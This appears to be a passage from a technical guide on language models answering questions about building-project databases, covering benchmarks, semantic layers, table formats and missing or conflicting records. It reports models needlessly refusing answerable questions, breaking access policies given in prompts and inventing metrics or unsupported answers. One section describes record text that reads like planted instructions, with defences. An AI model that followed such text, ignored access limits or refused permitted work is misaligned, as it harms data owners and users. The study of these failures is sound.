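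Errors in the answer key are a further reason for caution. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin and Zhu, 2026) found faults in 62.8 per cent of the 121 Spider 2.0-Snow examples whose reference queries are public. One reference query had swapped latitude and longitude. The maintainers have revised the key since that audit, and *Spider 2.0-AIFunc* (2026) reports that many questions have several valid answers. A high score on the benchmark is real progress, but it is weak evidence that a system can apply one company's definitions. *EntSQL* (2026) tests that more directly, with 1,066 questions that depend on internal business rules. The best system averaged 15.9 per cent when it received the company's full documents, and short extracts containing the relevant rule worked better.

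### Writing the definitions down

A semantic layer is a maintained set of approved definitions, filters and joins placed between users and a database. For the office example, one entry might look like this:

```
metric: office_space
formula: SUM(room.net_area)
one row is: a room
approved join: room.storey_id = storey.id
required filter: room.use = 'Office'
```

A metric is a figure with an agreed calculation. When an entry defines "office space", the language model no longer has to guess what the term means. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026) describes this change as a move from translating arbitrary language into SQL to the better-defined task of matching the question to approved concepts.

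The definitions can be written in a document in the language model's context, though the model may apply them incorrectly or not at all. They can also be built into software that accepts a request for a named metric and generates the SQL itself, so a request for an undefined metric produces an error.

Rumiantsau and Fokeev (2026), in *Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics*, tested whether a short document of definitions helps language models query a retail database. Three models each wrote one query for each of 100 questions, first with only the schema and then with the document added. The researchers later excluded one question. Adding the document raised accuracy from 45.5–50.5 per cent to 67.7–68.7 per cent, a gain of 17 to 23 points depending on the model. The researchers describe the document as 4 KB but give its length as 8,969 characters, about twice that. One table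 held a daily snapshot of stock. Without the document, the models often added the daily figures together, which made the total about 1,000 times too large.

Both researchers work at Cube, which sells semantic-layer software, and the document's author knew the dataset, though not the final wording of the questions. But Ye, an independent researcher, also found large gains in *Which Part of the Context Layer Does the Work?* (2026). The test used payments data in which a blank in a fee rule means the rule applies to every value. Ye let four language models look up definitions through a set of tools, then removed the explanations but left the tools unchanged. The tools alone improved accuracy on hard questions by 0 to 15 points over the bare schema, and restoring the explanations added another 26 to 36 points.

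How the language model receives definitions also affects how fully its queries apply them. When Ye pasted the same knowledge into a long prompt, only 3 to 9 per cent of the relevant queries contained all six conditions of the fee rule, compared with 39 to 98 per cent when the model could look up that one rule. It therefore makes sense on a project with hundreds of definitions to supply only the few that a question needs, as long as the system can find them.

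### How GROUND checks a query

A language model given a document of definitions can still write a query that doesn't follow them. *GROUND* (Pillai, July 2026) added checks that a query must pass before it runs. For example, a manager responsible for the West region asks, "What was service revenue last month?"

1. The software puts the approved definitions, joins and filters into the context, together with the manager's row-level access rule, which limits the records this user may see to the West region.
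2. The language model returns a query or an abstention, such as a request for clarification or a statement that the metric is undefined.
3. A program checks that the query's tables and columns exist, that its formula and joins match approved ones, and that it counts at the right level. It also looks for the required filters, the access rule and signs of needless expense.
4. If a check fails, the program adds the list of faults to the context. The language model then corrects the query or abstains, with up to three revisions.
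5. The database runs a query that passes, and the answer comes with the SQL, definitions and filters behind it.

Pillai compared GROUND with three simpler systems, all using Claude Opus 4.8. One received the full schema, one only retrieved parts of it, and one the approved metric definitions without checks. The first test had 100 questions about synthetic car-retail data. The correct response was a query for 82 of them and an abstention for 18. The second test had 40 questions about real US vehicle-safety data, including 271,718 consumer complaints.

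| | Full schema | Retrieved schema | Definitions only | GROUND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic: correct values | 0% | 0% | 50.0% | 95.1% |
| Synthetic: required filter missing | 78% | 53% | 0% | 0% |
| Synthetic: access limit violated | 78% | 53% | 35% | 0% |
| Vehicle safety: correct values | 65% | 62% | 68% | 100% |
| Vehicle safety: required filter missing | 73% | 63% | 0% | 0% |
| Vehicle safety: access limit violated | 33% | 25% | 33% | 0% |

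The scores of zero are due more to missing information than to poor SQL. "Service revenue" at this company covers only closed, retail, posted work at active dealers, and the schema doesn't show this. GROUND missed four values on the synthetic data. One answer had the right numbers in a different layout, and the other three questions didn't specify a year, so GROUND used the current year to date.

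The synthetic test also favours GROUND, because most of the test's correct queries came from the semantic layer that GROUND uses. Pillai wrote the correct queries for the vehicle-safety test by hand, and GROUND averaged 97.1 per cent in three later runs of those questions. In both tests, GROUND's counts of zero filter and access violations may be too low, because the program that checks the queries also scores them and could miss the same violation twice.

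### Definitions do not set access limits

Pillai's central finding is that exact definitions did not keep users within their access limits. Pillai writes that the definitions-only system violated those limits on 35 to 47 per cent of questions, but the results tables give 35 per cent on the synthetic data and 33 per cent on the vehicle-safety data. The checks found no violations with GROUND.

The comparison is less decisive than it sounds, because the definitions-only system was given the user's identity but not the access rule specifying which rows that user could see. GROUND received the rule and also checked its queries for it, but only 9 of 82 needed revising, so most of the improvement probably came from stating the rule. The experiment shows that a definition of revenue doesn't specify who may see it, but not how often a language model would break an access rule it had been given.

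In *Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control*, Fei and Yang (2026) tested whether language models follow access policies given in the prompt, using 21,502 combinations of question and user role. The policies governed which tables and columns a role could use, and for which operations, but not which rows. Many models, especially those with openly available weights, still wrote forbidden queries, and some did so after applying the policy correctly in their reasoning. Fine-tuning the models and adding worked examples to the prompt did little to reduce the violations.

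Stating a rule in the prompt is therefore not enough to protect confidential data. Fei and Yang recommend having the database enforce the rule, since it can apply the tenant condition to every query regardless of what the language model writes. *Policy-Conditioned Constrained Decoding for Column-Level Access Control in Text-to-SQL* (2026) describes another option, masking forbidden column names as the language model writes, but this would not keep Birch's rows out of Alder's total.

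Database enforcement can lead to wrong answers if it silently removes rows. If the user asked for all office space on Level 2 of the main building, regardless of tenant, the database would still return 63, and it would be wrong to present this as the total for the level. The figure has to be labelled as covering only Alder's rooms.

### Cost and made-up metrics

GROUND used an average of 10,714 tokens per question, about five times as many as the system that received only the full schema, and took 7.8 seconds instead of 6.1. Most of the extra tokens came from putting the whole semantic layer into the context, and Pillai expects that caching this fixed text would reduce the cost.

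Pillai also wrote 40 adversarial questions about the vehicle-safety data. Sixteen asked for plausible metrics, such as an "injury rate", that the semantic layer neither defined nor listed as undefined. Across three runs with each of four language models, GROUND still had no detected filter or access violations, but it did make up metrics. With Claude Opus 4.8, it made up metrics on 7.5 per cent of the questions, and in all three runs it made up a formula for year-over-year change instead of reporting that no approved one existed.

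The checks also did not improve the accuracy of weaker language models. GPT-5.2 got 60 per cent of the values right with GROUND and an average of 61 per cent with the two schema-based systems. For Llama 3.3 70B, the figures were 25 and 32 per cent. Pillai suggests that the long context made it harder for Llama to write a working query.

Software that generates SQL only for named metrics would have prevented the invented growth formula, because the semantic layer contained no such metric. But as Ye points out, a ready-made calculation does not help with a question that nobody anticipated. A building project could reasonably use fixed calculations for figures that people rely on repeatedly, such as lettable area, and let the language model write other queries provided that the answer states the formula it used.

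## How a language model reads records placed in its context

After a query returns the right rows under the right definitions, the language model still has to read them. A database keeps each value in its own cell, but the context is a single string of tokens, so the model has to work out from word order and punctuation which door and property each value belongs to.

### The four doors in two formats

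In CSV, a plain format that puts the property names in the first line and separates values with commas, the four corridor doors look like this:

```
door,FireRating,Brandschutz
D-101,60,
D-102,30,
D-103,,
D-104,,60
```

JSON can carry more of the building model's structure. The door types and the name of the vendor's set are invented here:

```
{"FireRating unit": "minutes",
 "doors": [
  {"id": "D-101", "type": "T-1", "Pset_DoorCommon": {"FireRating": "60"}},
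  {"id": "D-102", "type": "T-2", "Pset_DoorCommon": {"FireRating": "30"}},
  {"id": "D-103", "type": "T-3", "Pset_DoorCommon": {"FireRating": null}},
  {"id": "D-104", "type": "T-3", "Pset_DoorCommon": {"FireRating": null},
   "VendorSet": {"Brandschutz": "60"}}]}
```

| | CSV version | JSON version |
|---|---|---|
| Units | Lost | Kept, but only because someone added a line for them |
| Property names | Once, at the top | Beside every value, with the property set |
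| Blanks | Nothing between the commas | null, or no entry at all |
| Identifiers | Door numbers | Door numbers and type numbers |
| Links | None | From each value to its set and each door to its type |

A designer could also add the unit and the type number to the CSV, but blanks are harder to fix. *JTON* (2026), which proposes a more compact variant of JSON, notes that CSV cannot distinguish text from a number, a null or a true/false value. In IFC, a property can be missing or be listed without a value. JSON can show the difference by leaving out the missing property and writing null for the empty one, but CSV shows the same gap for both.

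An empty cell can also cause a language model to confuse columns. *Reasoning by Commented Code for Table Question Answering* (2026) describes a table in which two consecutive vertical bars stood for an empty cell. The language model associated the empty cells with neighbouring columns. The same error in the CSV above would give D-104 a FireRating of 60, and the answer would no longer show that this figure came from Brandschutz. *ASTRA* (2026) reports a similar problem in a search for records with an empty summary. One system's text format had no distinct marker for blanks, and its language model invented results, while a line of code that tested each record found all 26. These are single cases, but writing "null" or "not recorded" in every empty cell is an easy precaution.

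Spreadsheets lose more information when they are converted to text for the context. *FinSheet-Bench* (Ravnik, Ličen and colleagues, 2026) describes a common conversion from Excel to comma-separated text that keeps the value of a merged cell only in the top-left position, so a storey name that spans twelve doors would end up beside the first door alone. The conversion also drops colours, borders and number formats, including any unit that Excel displays but does not store in the cell. Layout affects the accuracy of newer systems too. In the *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), GPT-5.5 correctly answered 86 per cent of questions about formal Excel tables, but only 55 per cent of questions about cell ranges that merely looked like tables.

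### Matching a value to its row and column

In *Table Serialization Determines Which Relations Language Models Preserve*, Ma, Chithanar and colleagues (2026) asked three language models to find the row with a certain value in one column and return that row's value in another column. Every table had 256 cells, with shapes ranging from 64 rows by 4 columns to 4 rows by 64 columns. The researchers wrote out each table both row by row and column by column, with each column's name beside its values in the column-by-column version.

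On the tallest tables, the language models scored 42 to 54 percentage points higher with row-by-row text than with column-by-column text. On the widest, they scored 35 to 59 points higher with column-by-column text. When they answered wrongly, they tended to find the right row but the wrong column in row-by-row text, and the right column but the wrong row in column-by-column text. This explains the difference in scores, because each layout keeps together the values of a row or of a column, but not both, and the model has to match the other by position. In a row of 64 values, for example, it has to match the 37th value to the 37th column name.

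Doors with forty properties each make a wide table. JSON should suit such a table because it puts each value beside its name and keeps each door's values together. *TABQAWORLD* (2026) found that answers were slightly more accurate with JSON than with Markdown or LaTeX, two other ways of writing tables as text, and links this to better look-ups. JSON did worse on calculations that run through several rows in order, because the repeated names make every row longer.

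### Stable averages and unstable answers

A table's format often makes little difference to a model's average score over many questions. In *LTEM*, Kim, Kang and Jung (2026) wrote 1,089 synthetic tables in six formats and asked five language models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, questions about them. Five formats scored between 80.8 and 81.3 per cent, and LaTeX scored 77.7. The formats differed more in length, with CSV averaging 149 tokens per table and HTML 392.

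The near tie probably overstates how well CSV handles these tables, many of which contain merged cells that CSV cannot express. The researchers kept only questions that two small language models also answered in line with the answer key. This filter likely removed many questions that depend on complicated structure.

Averages also conceal how much a single answer can vary. In *The Mighty ToRR* (2025), Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues tested 14 language models on ten sets of table tasks. They presented every table in 35 ways: seven formats, each with the table intact and with four rearrangements, such as shuffled rows. They then calculated a robustness score:

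robustness = 1 − average of (best score − worst score) on the same question

Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest robustness, 0.70, which means its score on a question still varied by an average of 0.30 on a 0-to-1 scale when only the presentation changed. No format was consistently best, and the choice of format changed any model's overall score by at most 0.06.

Those language models date from 2024, but the problem persists. Zhang, Ye and Zha (2026), in *Typed Decision Models on Tabular Data*, tested GPT-6 Luna Decisions, a version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna that returns a probability for each permitted answer instead of text. The model gave the same decision whenever they repeated an identical request. But when they asked it whether tables supported claims, 38.3 per cent of its verdicts changed under at least one of ten rewrites of the table that kept all the necessary information. Any single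 rewrite changed between 3 and 13 per cent of verdicts across the four systems of this kind in the study. Accuracy hardly changed, because the affected verdicts were mostly on borderline cases, where they were right about as often as wrong.

A system can test an answer by shuffling the rows, asking again and comparing the results. This is a better test than repeating the same question, which gave Laurenzi and colleagues the same wording five times. If the answer changes, it is unreliable and someone should check it, but an answer that stays the same may still be wrong.

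The order of records matters most when a question concerns the whole set. *Does Every Instance Count Equally?* (2026) varied where the majority of items appeared in the context. For every language model tested, accuracy differed by at least 40 points between the best and worst order, and it was generally highest when the majority came first. "Do most of these doors comply?" is a question of this kind, and a program can answer it by counting.

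### When to calculate in code

Ravnik and colleagues compared different operations on the same kind of data. They wrote 24 workbooks of synthetic investment data as comma-separated text, put a whole workbook in the context and asked ten language-model configurations about it, with no code involved.

| Question | All ten | Best three |
|---|---|---|
| Look up a simple fact | 89.1% | 93.6% |
| Total, average or maximum | 53.7% | 76.2% |
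| Count | 41.7% | 66.7% |
| Median of a ratio | 19.6% | 33.3% |

Language models scored much higher with built-in reasoning, in which they work through intermediate steps before answering. With the same prompt, GPT-5.2's score rose from 57.7 to 80.4 per cent and Claude Opus 4.6's from 66.7 to 80.2. These models date from early 2026 or before, and current ones may well do better. But a program can easily calculate a median, so there is little reason to risk an error by having a language model do it.

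The effect of table size is harder to isolate because larger workbooks also tended to have more complicated layouts. Models averaged 48.6 per cent on the workbook with the most companies, 152, compared with 86.2 per cent on the easiest workbook, although Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 82 per cent on the 152-company workbook. In the *Office Comprehension Benchmark*, accuracy was higher on larger workbooks.

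How much a table's size affects accuracy depends on the operation. Wang, Gan and Qi (2026), in *TableRoute*, compared tables of up to 2,048 tokens with tables of more than 6,144, using three older language models. Accuracy fell from 78.5 to 68.7 per cent on questions that only required picking out the right column, and from 74.7 to 44.9 per cent on questions that required counting, adding or averaging. *When Agent Memory Needs to Compute* (2026) found that a language model reading logs of software work miscounted even when every relevant step was visible, mostly by counting too many.

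Passing the calculation to a database helps if the values are in their own columns. Zhang, Maekawa and Bhutani (2025), in *Same Content, Different Representations*, compared two ways of answering the same questions about the same tables. GPT-4o answered 45.4 per cent correctly by reading the tables, while XiYan, a system in which GPT-4o writes SQL, answered 69.6 per cent correctly. They then merged some columns into sentences without changing the facts. Accuracy fell slightly for direct reading, to 41.9 per cent, but fell to 24.1 per cent for XiYan. A project that records fire ratings inside free-text descriptions would have the same problem, and would need to extract the ratings into their own column first.

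A language model can reasonably be used to read one rating from a short table and check that 30 is less than 60. Counts, totals, averages and sorting belong in code, as does any check that has to cover every door. Code can still give wrong answers, because exact arithmetic does not correct a mismatch between the question and the table's columns or values. In a sample of 200 failures on tables too large for the context, Wang and colleagues traced 52 per cent to such a mismatch.

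IFC stores fire ratings as text, and "120" sorts before "60" alphabetically, so a query that doesn't convert them to numbers would list a 120-minute door as rated below 60. In SQL, a blank rating also satisfies neither "below 60" nor "60 or more", so D-103 and D-104, whose ratings are blank, would be missing from both counts. The query should convert the ratings to numbers and count the blanks separately.

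### When training knowledge overrides a record

A language model's answer depends on both its context and what it learned in training. The two usually agree. But suppose a project ordered a special version of a well-known door with a rating of 30, and catalogue text in the model's training data lists the standard version's rating as 60. The model may answer 60 even though the correct record is in its context. Researchers call this kind of disagreement a context-memory conflict.

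*Memory vs. Context?* (2026) summarises attempts to find the parts of a language model that determine whether it relies on its context or on memorised knowledge. Earlier work found attention heads, components that pass information between tokens, that seemed to favour one or the other. Later work found that heads can switch roles when the degree of conflict between the two changes slightly, so adjusting one head is not a reliable fix.

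Estimates vary widely for how often language models keep a memorised answer when the context contradicts it. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) compares a study in which models kept the memorised answer 47 per cent of the time with another in which they followed the context 96 per cent of the time. The first study only swapped names in a passage, while the second supplied fluent text supporting the new answer. A database record differs from both because it gives a value with no supporting prose.

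Wang and Liu (2026), in *The Table Says Otherwise*, tested language models on tables that contradict facts the models may have learned in training. Their benchmark, ContraTable, uses a football database of players, clubs, countries, games and transfers. In a second version, they altered such facts, including capitals, stadiums, citizenships and dates of birth. They swapped names for other valid names, changed numbers and dates slightly, and updated related fields together. They left identifiers, links, and transfer and game records unchanged.

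They then prepared 214 matched pairs of questions, one for each version of the database, at three levels:

- **Look-up (61 pairs):** read one row of one table, sometimes with a simple calculation such as a player's age.
- **Joins (79 pairs):** follow links between tables, for example from a player to the country of citizenship.
- **Multi-table temporal reasoning (74 pairs):** first work out which rows matter, for example the latest transfer before a date, then compare, count or read values.

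GPT-5.5 drafted the wording and the researchers reviewed it. A program computed the correct answers from whichever database the question used. The context always included the rows needed for the answer, along with some irrelevant ones. The language model was not told which version it had.

Wang and Liu used GPT-4o to mark each response right or wrong, giving it the correct answer and the supporting rows. They had it assess the explanation as well as the answer, because a "yes" can be right by luck. They checked samples by hand and revised the marking instructions several times before finalizing them, but they do not report how often GPT-4o agreed with human markers.

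The table covers the six strongest of the ten language models. It shows the percentage of correct answers on the original database, followed in brackets by the change in percentage points on the altered one. The other four models scored below 62 per cent overall even on the original.

| Language model | Look-up | Joins | Multi-table temporal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 98.4 (+1.6) | 94.9 (−6.3) | 94.6 (−5.4) |
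| GPT-5.4-Mini | 100 (no change) | 94.9 (−10.1) | 77.0 (−18.9) |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 98.4 (−1.6) | 89.9 (−20.3) | 66.2 (−10.8) |
| Gemma-4-E4B-it | 96.7 (+1.6) | 92.4 (−20.3) | 59.5 (−14.9) |
| Gemma-4-E2B-it | 91.8 (−4.9) | 74.7 (−31.6) | 45.9 (−12.2) |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 88.5 (−19.7) | 78.5 (−43.0) | 40.5 (−9.5) |

GPT-5.4-Mini's accuracy did not fall on look-ups, but it fell by 10.13 points (8 questions) on joins and 18.92 points (14 questions) on temporal questions. Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite lost only five questions on joins and four on temporal reasoning, and its overall accuracy fell from 95.79 to 92.06 per cent. It answered one more look-up correctly in the altered version because it had misread a badly worded question in the original.

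Wang and Liu conclude that language models rely more on familiar facts as the reasoning gets harder. Joins caused larger losses in accuracy than look-ups for the six language models in the table, but GPT-5.4-Mini is the only one of the ten whose loss grew again on temporal questions. The researchers correctly point out that a weak language model has less accuracy left to lose on hard questions, but this doesn't explain the result for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, which had plenty left. Another possible reason is that some temporal questions depend mainly on the transfer and game records, which the researchers left unchanged.

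The loss also does not measure reliance on memory directly. Wang and Liu have not yet tested what the language models know without the tables, or systematically checked whether the wrong answers match real-world facts. They read explanations for answers that changed, and many cited real-world knowledge instead of the table. Memory is therefore a likely cause of many errors, but the proportion it causes is unknown.

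The prompt contained instructions to use only the supplied tables and to give a short answer followed by a brief explanation, but no instruction to reason step by step. The language model therefore explained any join only after answering. Writing down each row first might reduce the losses, which is plausible given the gains that Ravnik and colleagues saw from built-in reasoning. However, more steps could also give the model more chances to bring in a remembered fact, so only a test with both prompts would show whether the change helps.

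Having a database perform the joins avoids much of the problem, because the database uses only the records it stores. The language model could still write a fact it learned in training into the query, for instance by listing Spanish football clubs by name instead of filtering on the country column.

ContraTable uses famous facts, but the fire rating of D-102 is unlikely to appear in any training text. On a building project, conflicts between the records and what the language model learned in training seem more likely over catalogue products, common standards and well-known buildings. A team can check its own system the same way, by altering a few values of this kind in a copy of the building model and seeing whether the answers change.

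### Text fields that read like instructions

Records also contain free text, such as descriptions and comments, and some of it may read like an instruction, whether someone wrote it for a colleague or planted it deliberately. The language model receives this text in the same string of tokens as the user's request, so it may follow the text instead of treating it as data. One defence is to label the records as data, keep them apart from the system's own rules and leave out text fields that the question does not need. A language model can still ignore the labels, as many of the language models Fei and Yang tested ignored access policies in their prompts, so software should also limit the language model's permissions. A system that only answers questions needs to read the relevant records, but not to edit the building model or send messages. A program can also check the values in the answer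 against the records, and a person can approve any proposed change before it takes effect.

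## Missing, contradictory and out-of-scope records

A language model can read every value correctly and still be unable to answer a question from the records. D-103 is the simplest case, because its fire rating is blank in every property set and on its type. A blank can mean at least four things, each requiring a different response.

| Meaning of the blank | How it could arise for D-103 | Right response |
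|---|---|---|
| Not applicable | The project's fire strategy exempts this door | Leave the door out of the check and give the exemption as the reason |
| Not yet decided | The designer hasn't chosen the door | Report that the choice is open and that the door will need 60 minutes |
| Not entered | The door has a rating, but nobody typed it in | Ask for the certificate or a look at the door's label |
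| Stored elsewhere | The rating is in a separate door schedule | Fetch it and name the schedule as the source |

Until someone finds out which of these applies, the answer can state only that the building model holds no fire rating for D-103.

The IFC standard gives a way to recover some missing values. According to buildingSMART's *IFC 4.3.2.20250219 (IFC4X3_ADD2) under development* (2025), a door's missing OverallWidth should come from the geometry of the opening that holds the door, so answering that the width is unknown would be a needless abstention. D-103's missing fire rating has no such fallback, because it can't be derived from the door's shape.

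A project can also record why a value is absent. IFC's list of values for an element's status includes both NOTKNOWN and UNSET. *IFC-consistent building alteration categories*, a help page for Allplan's design software, translates these as "Unknown" and "Not specified". FireRating is free text and has no such codes. A team could type "to be decided" into it, but a program that converts ratings to numbers might then fail. It is safer to put the reason in the optional description that buildingSMART allows beside a property's value.

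### Conflicts and records that should not count

Suppose the building model gives D-101 a rating of 60, but the contractor's door schedule gives 30. *ConflictScore* (2026) would classify this as a conflict, since at least one source supports the claim that the rating is 60 and at least one contradicts it. The answer should give both values with their sources, followed by a question about which is right. If the project has a rule for this, for example that the schedule takes precedence once the doors are on order, the answer can apply the rule, with a note that it did.

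The system should leave out superseded records rather than treat them as contradictions. If revision C of the schedule replaces revision B, a value in B is not evidence against C. The file's date isn't enough to establish that B has been replaced, because someone may have exported it again yesterday.

Other records are accurate but outside the question. In a renovation, the building model also includes doors that the builders will remove. The Status property in buildingSMART's *Pset_DoorCommon* can label a door as new, existing, temporary or due for demolition, and the question determines which of these count. The answer to "How many doors will the corridor have after the renovation?" should exclude doors due for demolition. The answer to "Which doors would hold back a fire today?" should include them if they are still in place, but exclude new doors not yet installed. Both answers should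 state which doors they include. Rejected design options are harder to filter out because no standard status value means "rejected". Unless the project marks its options another way, the language model needs the user to identify the current one.

### RADAR and the repair of flawed tables

*RADAR* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models can detect flaws in a table and work around them. Experts chose 53 questions about real tables and wrote programs that damaged the tables in five ways. Every question still had one correct answer. To reach it, the model had to work out the damaged value from other cells or, where that was impossible, drop the row. The prompt included an instruction to look for all five kinds of flaw.

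This table shows the percentage of correct answers from three of the nine configurations tested, all with the ability to run code.

| Flaw | Example | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 100 | 84.9 | 98.1 |
| Missing value | An empty cell | 50.9 | 73.6 | 37.7 |
| Bad value | 9999 or "TEST" | 54.7 | 54.7 | 41.5 |
| Outlier | A resting heart rate of 220 | 83.3 | 64.6 | 60.4 |
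| Inconsistent format | "22 lbs" and "22 pounds" | 79.2 | 73.6 | 73.6 |
| Contradiction | A taxi ride that ends before it starts | 41.1 | 44.6 | 30.4 |

Code helped more with arithmetic than with flawed data. It raised o4-mini's score by 17 points on clean tables, but by only 2 on missing values and 9 on contradictions. With code, o4-mini did better when the right response was to drop a row (67.6 per cent) than when it had to work out a value (44.8 per cent). Gu and colleagues observed that code let language models apply routines such as dropping incomplete rows without identifying the problem. In the corridor, a model using that routine would remove D-103 and D-104 and report that one door out of two fails.

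Because every question in RADAR has an answer, the test can't show whether a language model stops when there is none.

### How TrustDABench breaks the path to an answer

Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TrustDABench*, tested exactly this. Their central idea is the evidence-supported path, a chain of steps from the question to the answer in which every step has the data it needs. For the corridor, the steps are to find the doors, read their ratings, compare each with 60 and list those that fall short. For a path of K steps, the condition for reaching the answer is:

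F₁R₁ × F₂R₂ × … × F_K R_K = 1

F is 1 if the data for a step are accurate, sufficient and consistent, and R is 1 if the language model can carry out the step. Each is 0 if its condition is not met. Any zero makes the product zero, so a missing rating for D-103 prevents a complete answer however capable the model is.

The researchers took answerable questions from two existing datasets about spreadsheets and CSV files, and used seven methods to set F to 0 at one or more steps. The door examples below are invented.

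| Break | What it would mean for the doors | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| Missing field | The FireRating column is gone | 396 |
| Missing data | The column is there, but D-102's rating is blank | 282 |
| Missing file | The question compares two storeys, and one storey's file is absent | 32 |
| Missing data for a later step | The question asks what replacing the failing doors will cost, and there are no prices | 121 |
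| Missing structure | One sheet combines the doors of all storeys, with no storey column | 18 |
| Conflicting values | D-101 appears twice, with 60 and with 30 | 148 |
| Conflicting headers | The fire and acoustic ratings are both in columns named FireRating | 208 |

Language models chose, made and checked the changes. Shi and colleagues write that the checking model did not see the plan for the change, but the prompt they print for these tests includes that plan. The human review that followed is therefore an important safeguard. Ten experts each reviewed an assigned share of the candidates, and a test was kept only if at least 90 per cent of its votes were "valid". About 86 per cent of the candidates passed, leaving 1,205 unanswerable questions.

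Eight language models then worked on the questions with tools for running code, and another language model marked their answers:

- **1 point, full refusal:** the answer declines or asks for clarification, gives the right reason and offers no concrete result.
- **0.5 points, partial refusal:** the answer mentions the problem but still offers a speculative or substitute result.
- **0 points, no refusal:** the answer ignores the problem, gives the wrong reason or is unusable.

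The overall refusal score is the average of the scores on two question sets, with each partial refusal counted as half. On the spreadsheet questions, GPT-5.5 refused fully 12.99 per cent of the time and partially 20.46 per cent of the time, so it scored 12.99 + 20.46 ÷ 2 = 23.22 per cent. It scored 25.19 per cent on the other set, which gives the overall 24.21 per cent in the table below. The table's last column comes from the companion tests on layout.

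| Language model | Refusal score (higher is better) | Failures after a harmless change (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 24.21% | 13.23% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 14.92% | 11.67% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 13.58% | 9.10% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 12.16% | 13.17% |
| GLM-5.2 | 9.10% | 10.56% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 7.50% | 36.99% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.98% | 12.04% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 6.04% | 16.79% |

Even GPT-5.5 gave no valid refusal on about two thirds of the questions. Conflicting information was far harder for the models than missing information. Across all eight language models, the score was 16.49 per cent when the researchers had deleted information and 0.46 per cent when they had introduced a conflict. No model scored above 1.54 per cent on conflicts.

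The benchmark's marking is strict, and a reasonable analyst would disagree with it on some questions. One question asked for the suppliers' average transaction amount when one supplier's amount was blank. Gemini 3 Pro averaged the other 20 suppliers, but the benchmark required it to report that an exact average was impossible. RADAR, by contrast, treats dropping the row as correct when the value can't be recovered. The better rule depends on how the answer will be used. An average door width reported as "from 199 of 200 doors" is still useful, but a fire check has to include every door.

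The definition of a full refusal also fits poorly with some of the benchmark's own examples. One question asked for the five best-selling vehicles and their battery brands, but the brands were missing. Shi and colleagues say the correct response is to give the ranking and explain that the brands are unknown. Under a literal reading of their marking scheme, this answer would not earn full marks because it contains a concrete result. This strictness can't explain most of the low scores, though, because an answer that disclosed the problem would still have earned half a point.

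### Changes that leave the answer intact

A system could get a high refusal score by refusing too often, so Shi and colleagues also wrote 1,135 tests in which changes to the files leave the correct answer the same. They used twelve kinds of change, such as shuffling rows, converting units, splitting a table into linked files or adding irrelevant columns. The failure rate covers only questions that the language model answered correctly before the change. Some failures may be due to chance, since a language model can answer the same question correctly once and incorrectly the next time. Comparing failure rates between kinds of change is therefore more informative than the rates themselves.

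The most harmful change for all eight language models was adding rows labelled as summaries, samples, simulated records, checks or controls rather than observations. The researchers added a few such rows at the end of the data, and a language model that included them got a different result. A door due for demolition poses the same problem, because only the value in the Status column distinguishes its record from the others. A filter in the query reliably removes such doors if someone has specified which statuses to exclude.

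Splitting records across several sheets, or merging sheets, was the second most harmful change for seven of the eight. Shuffling rows or columns and renaming headers did comparatively little harm.

### Why language models carry on

Shi and colleagues found that 74.8 per cent of the answers that earned no points on the spreadsheet questions were silent unsupported answers, which gave a result without mentioning a problem. In others, the language model recognised the gap but answered anyway, ran out of steps or returned nothing usable. The researchers attribute this to a path-following bias, meaning that once a language model finds a calculation that runs, it tends to continue instead of checking whether the data justify it.

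Three of their cases show how this happens:

- **Two columns named "Total Score".** GPT-5.5 compared them and found that they differed in 399 rows. It then used the one that the spreadsheet-reading software had left without a suffix, and reported that 58.48 per cent of staff were high performers. The other column gives 69.79 per cent.
- **Two quantities for one product.** A ledger listed the same model of range hood twice, with 43 and 25 units. The correct total was 1,151 or 1,133, depending on which entry was right. Claude Sonnet 5 added both and reported 1,176.
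- **A missing list.** A question asked how many people appeared in both of two files. Qwen3.6 27B noted that one file was absent and answered 0.

GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.6 27B had both found the evidence of a problem, so better detection alone would not have helped them. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) separately measures whether a language model detects missing information and whether it then abstains.

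Warning the language model helps somewhat. Shi and colleagues report, without giving figures, that describing the possible problems in the prompt raised refusal scores significantly, especially for stronger language models, but that the scores remained low. Gu and colleagues' prompt also contained a warning, and accuracy on damaged tables was still poor. Shi and colleagues conclude that checking the evidence should be a condition for continuing at every stage of an analysis.

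For conflicts, a program can do much of that checking. If a table lists each door's fire rating from every source, this query finds the doors with more than one value:

```
SELECT door
FROM fire_rating_by_source
GROUP BY door
HAVING COUNT(DISTINCT rating) > 1;
```

The query would also flag a door listed as "60" in one source and "EI 60" in another, so the project has to convert ratings to a common format first. The query can't find a conflict between columns with the same name, so the headers need a separate check. Both checks take little effort, and language models almost never reported these problems unless asked.

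### The cost of refusing too often

Other tests show language models refusing questions they could have answered. Gruenbaum, Porat and colleagues (2026), in *The Era by Eon Benchmark*, gave nine language models tools for searching a fictional company's sales, support and call records. Each model attempted 33 questions three times. The 891 runs produced 561 correct responses, 119 wrong answers and 99 refusals of answerable questions. The other 112 ended without a usable answer.

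| Language model | Correct | Wrong | Needless refusals | No usable answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76 | 0 | 10 | 13 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 69 | 17 | 13 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 66 | 0 | 17 | 16 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 42 | 41 | 14 | 2 |

GPT-5.4 mini needlessly refused more often than Claude Opus 4.8 and still gave 41 wrong answers, so frequent refusals don't indicate good judgement. The other three models in this table differ too little to be ranked on 33 questions.

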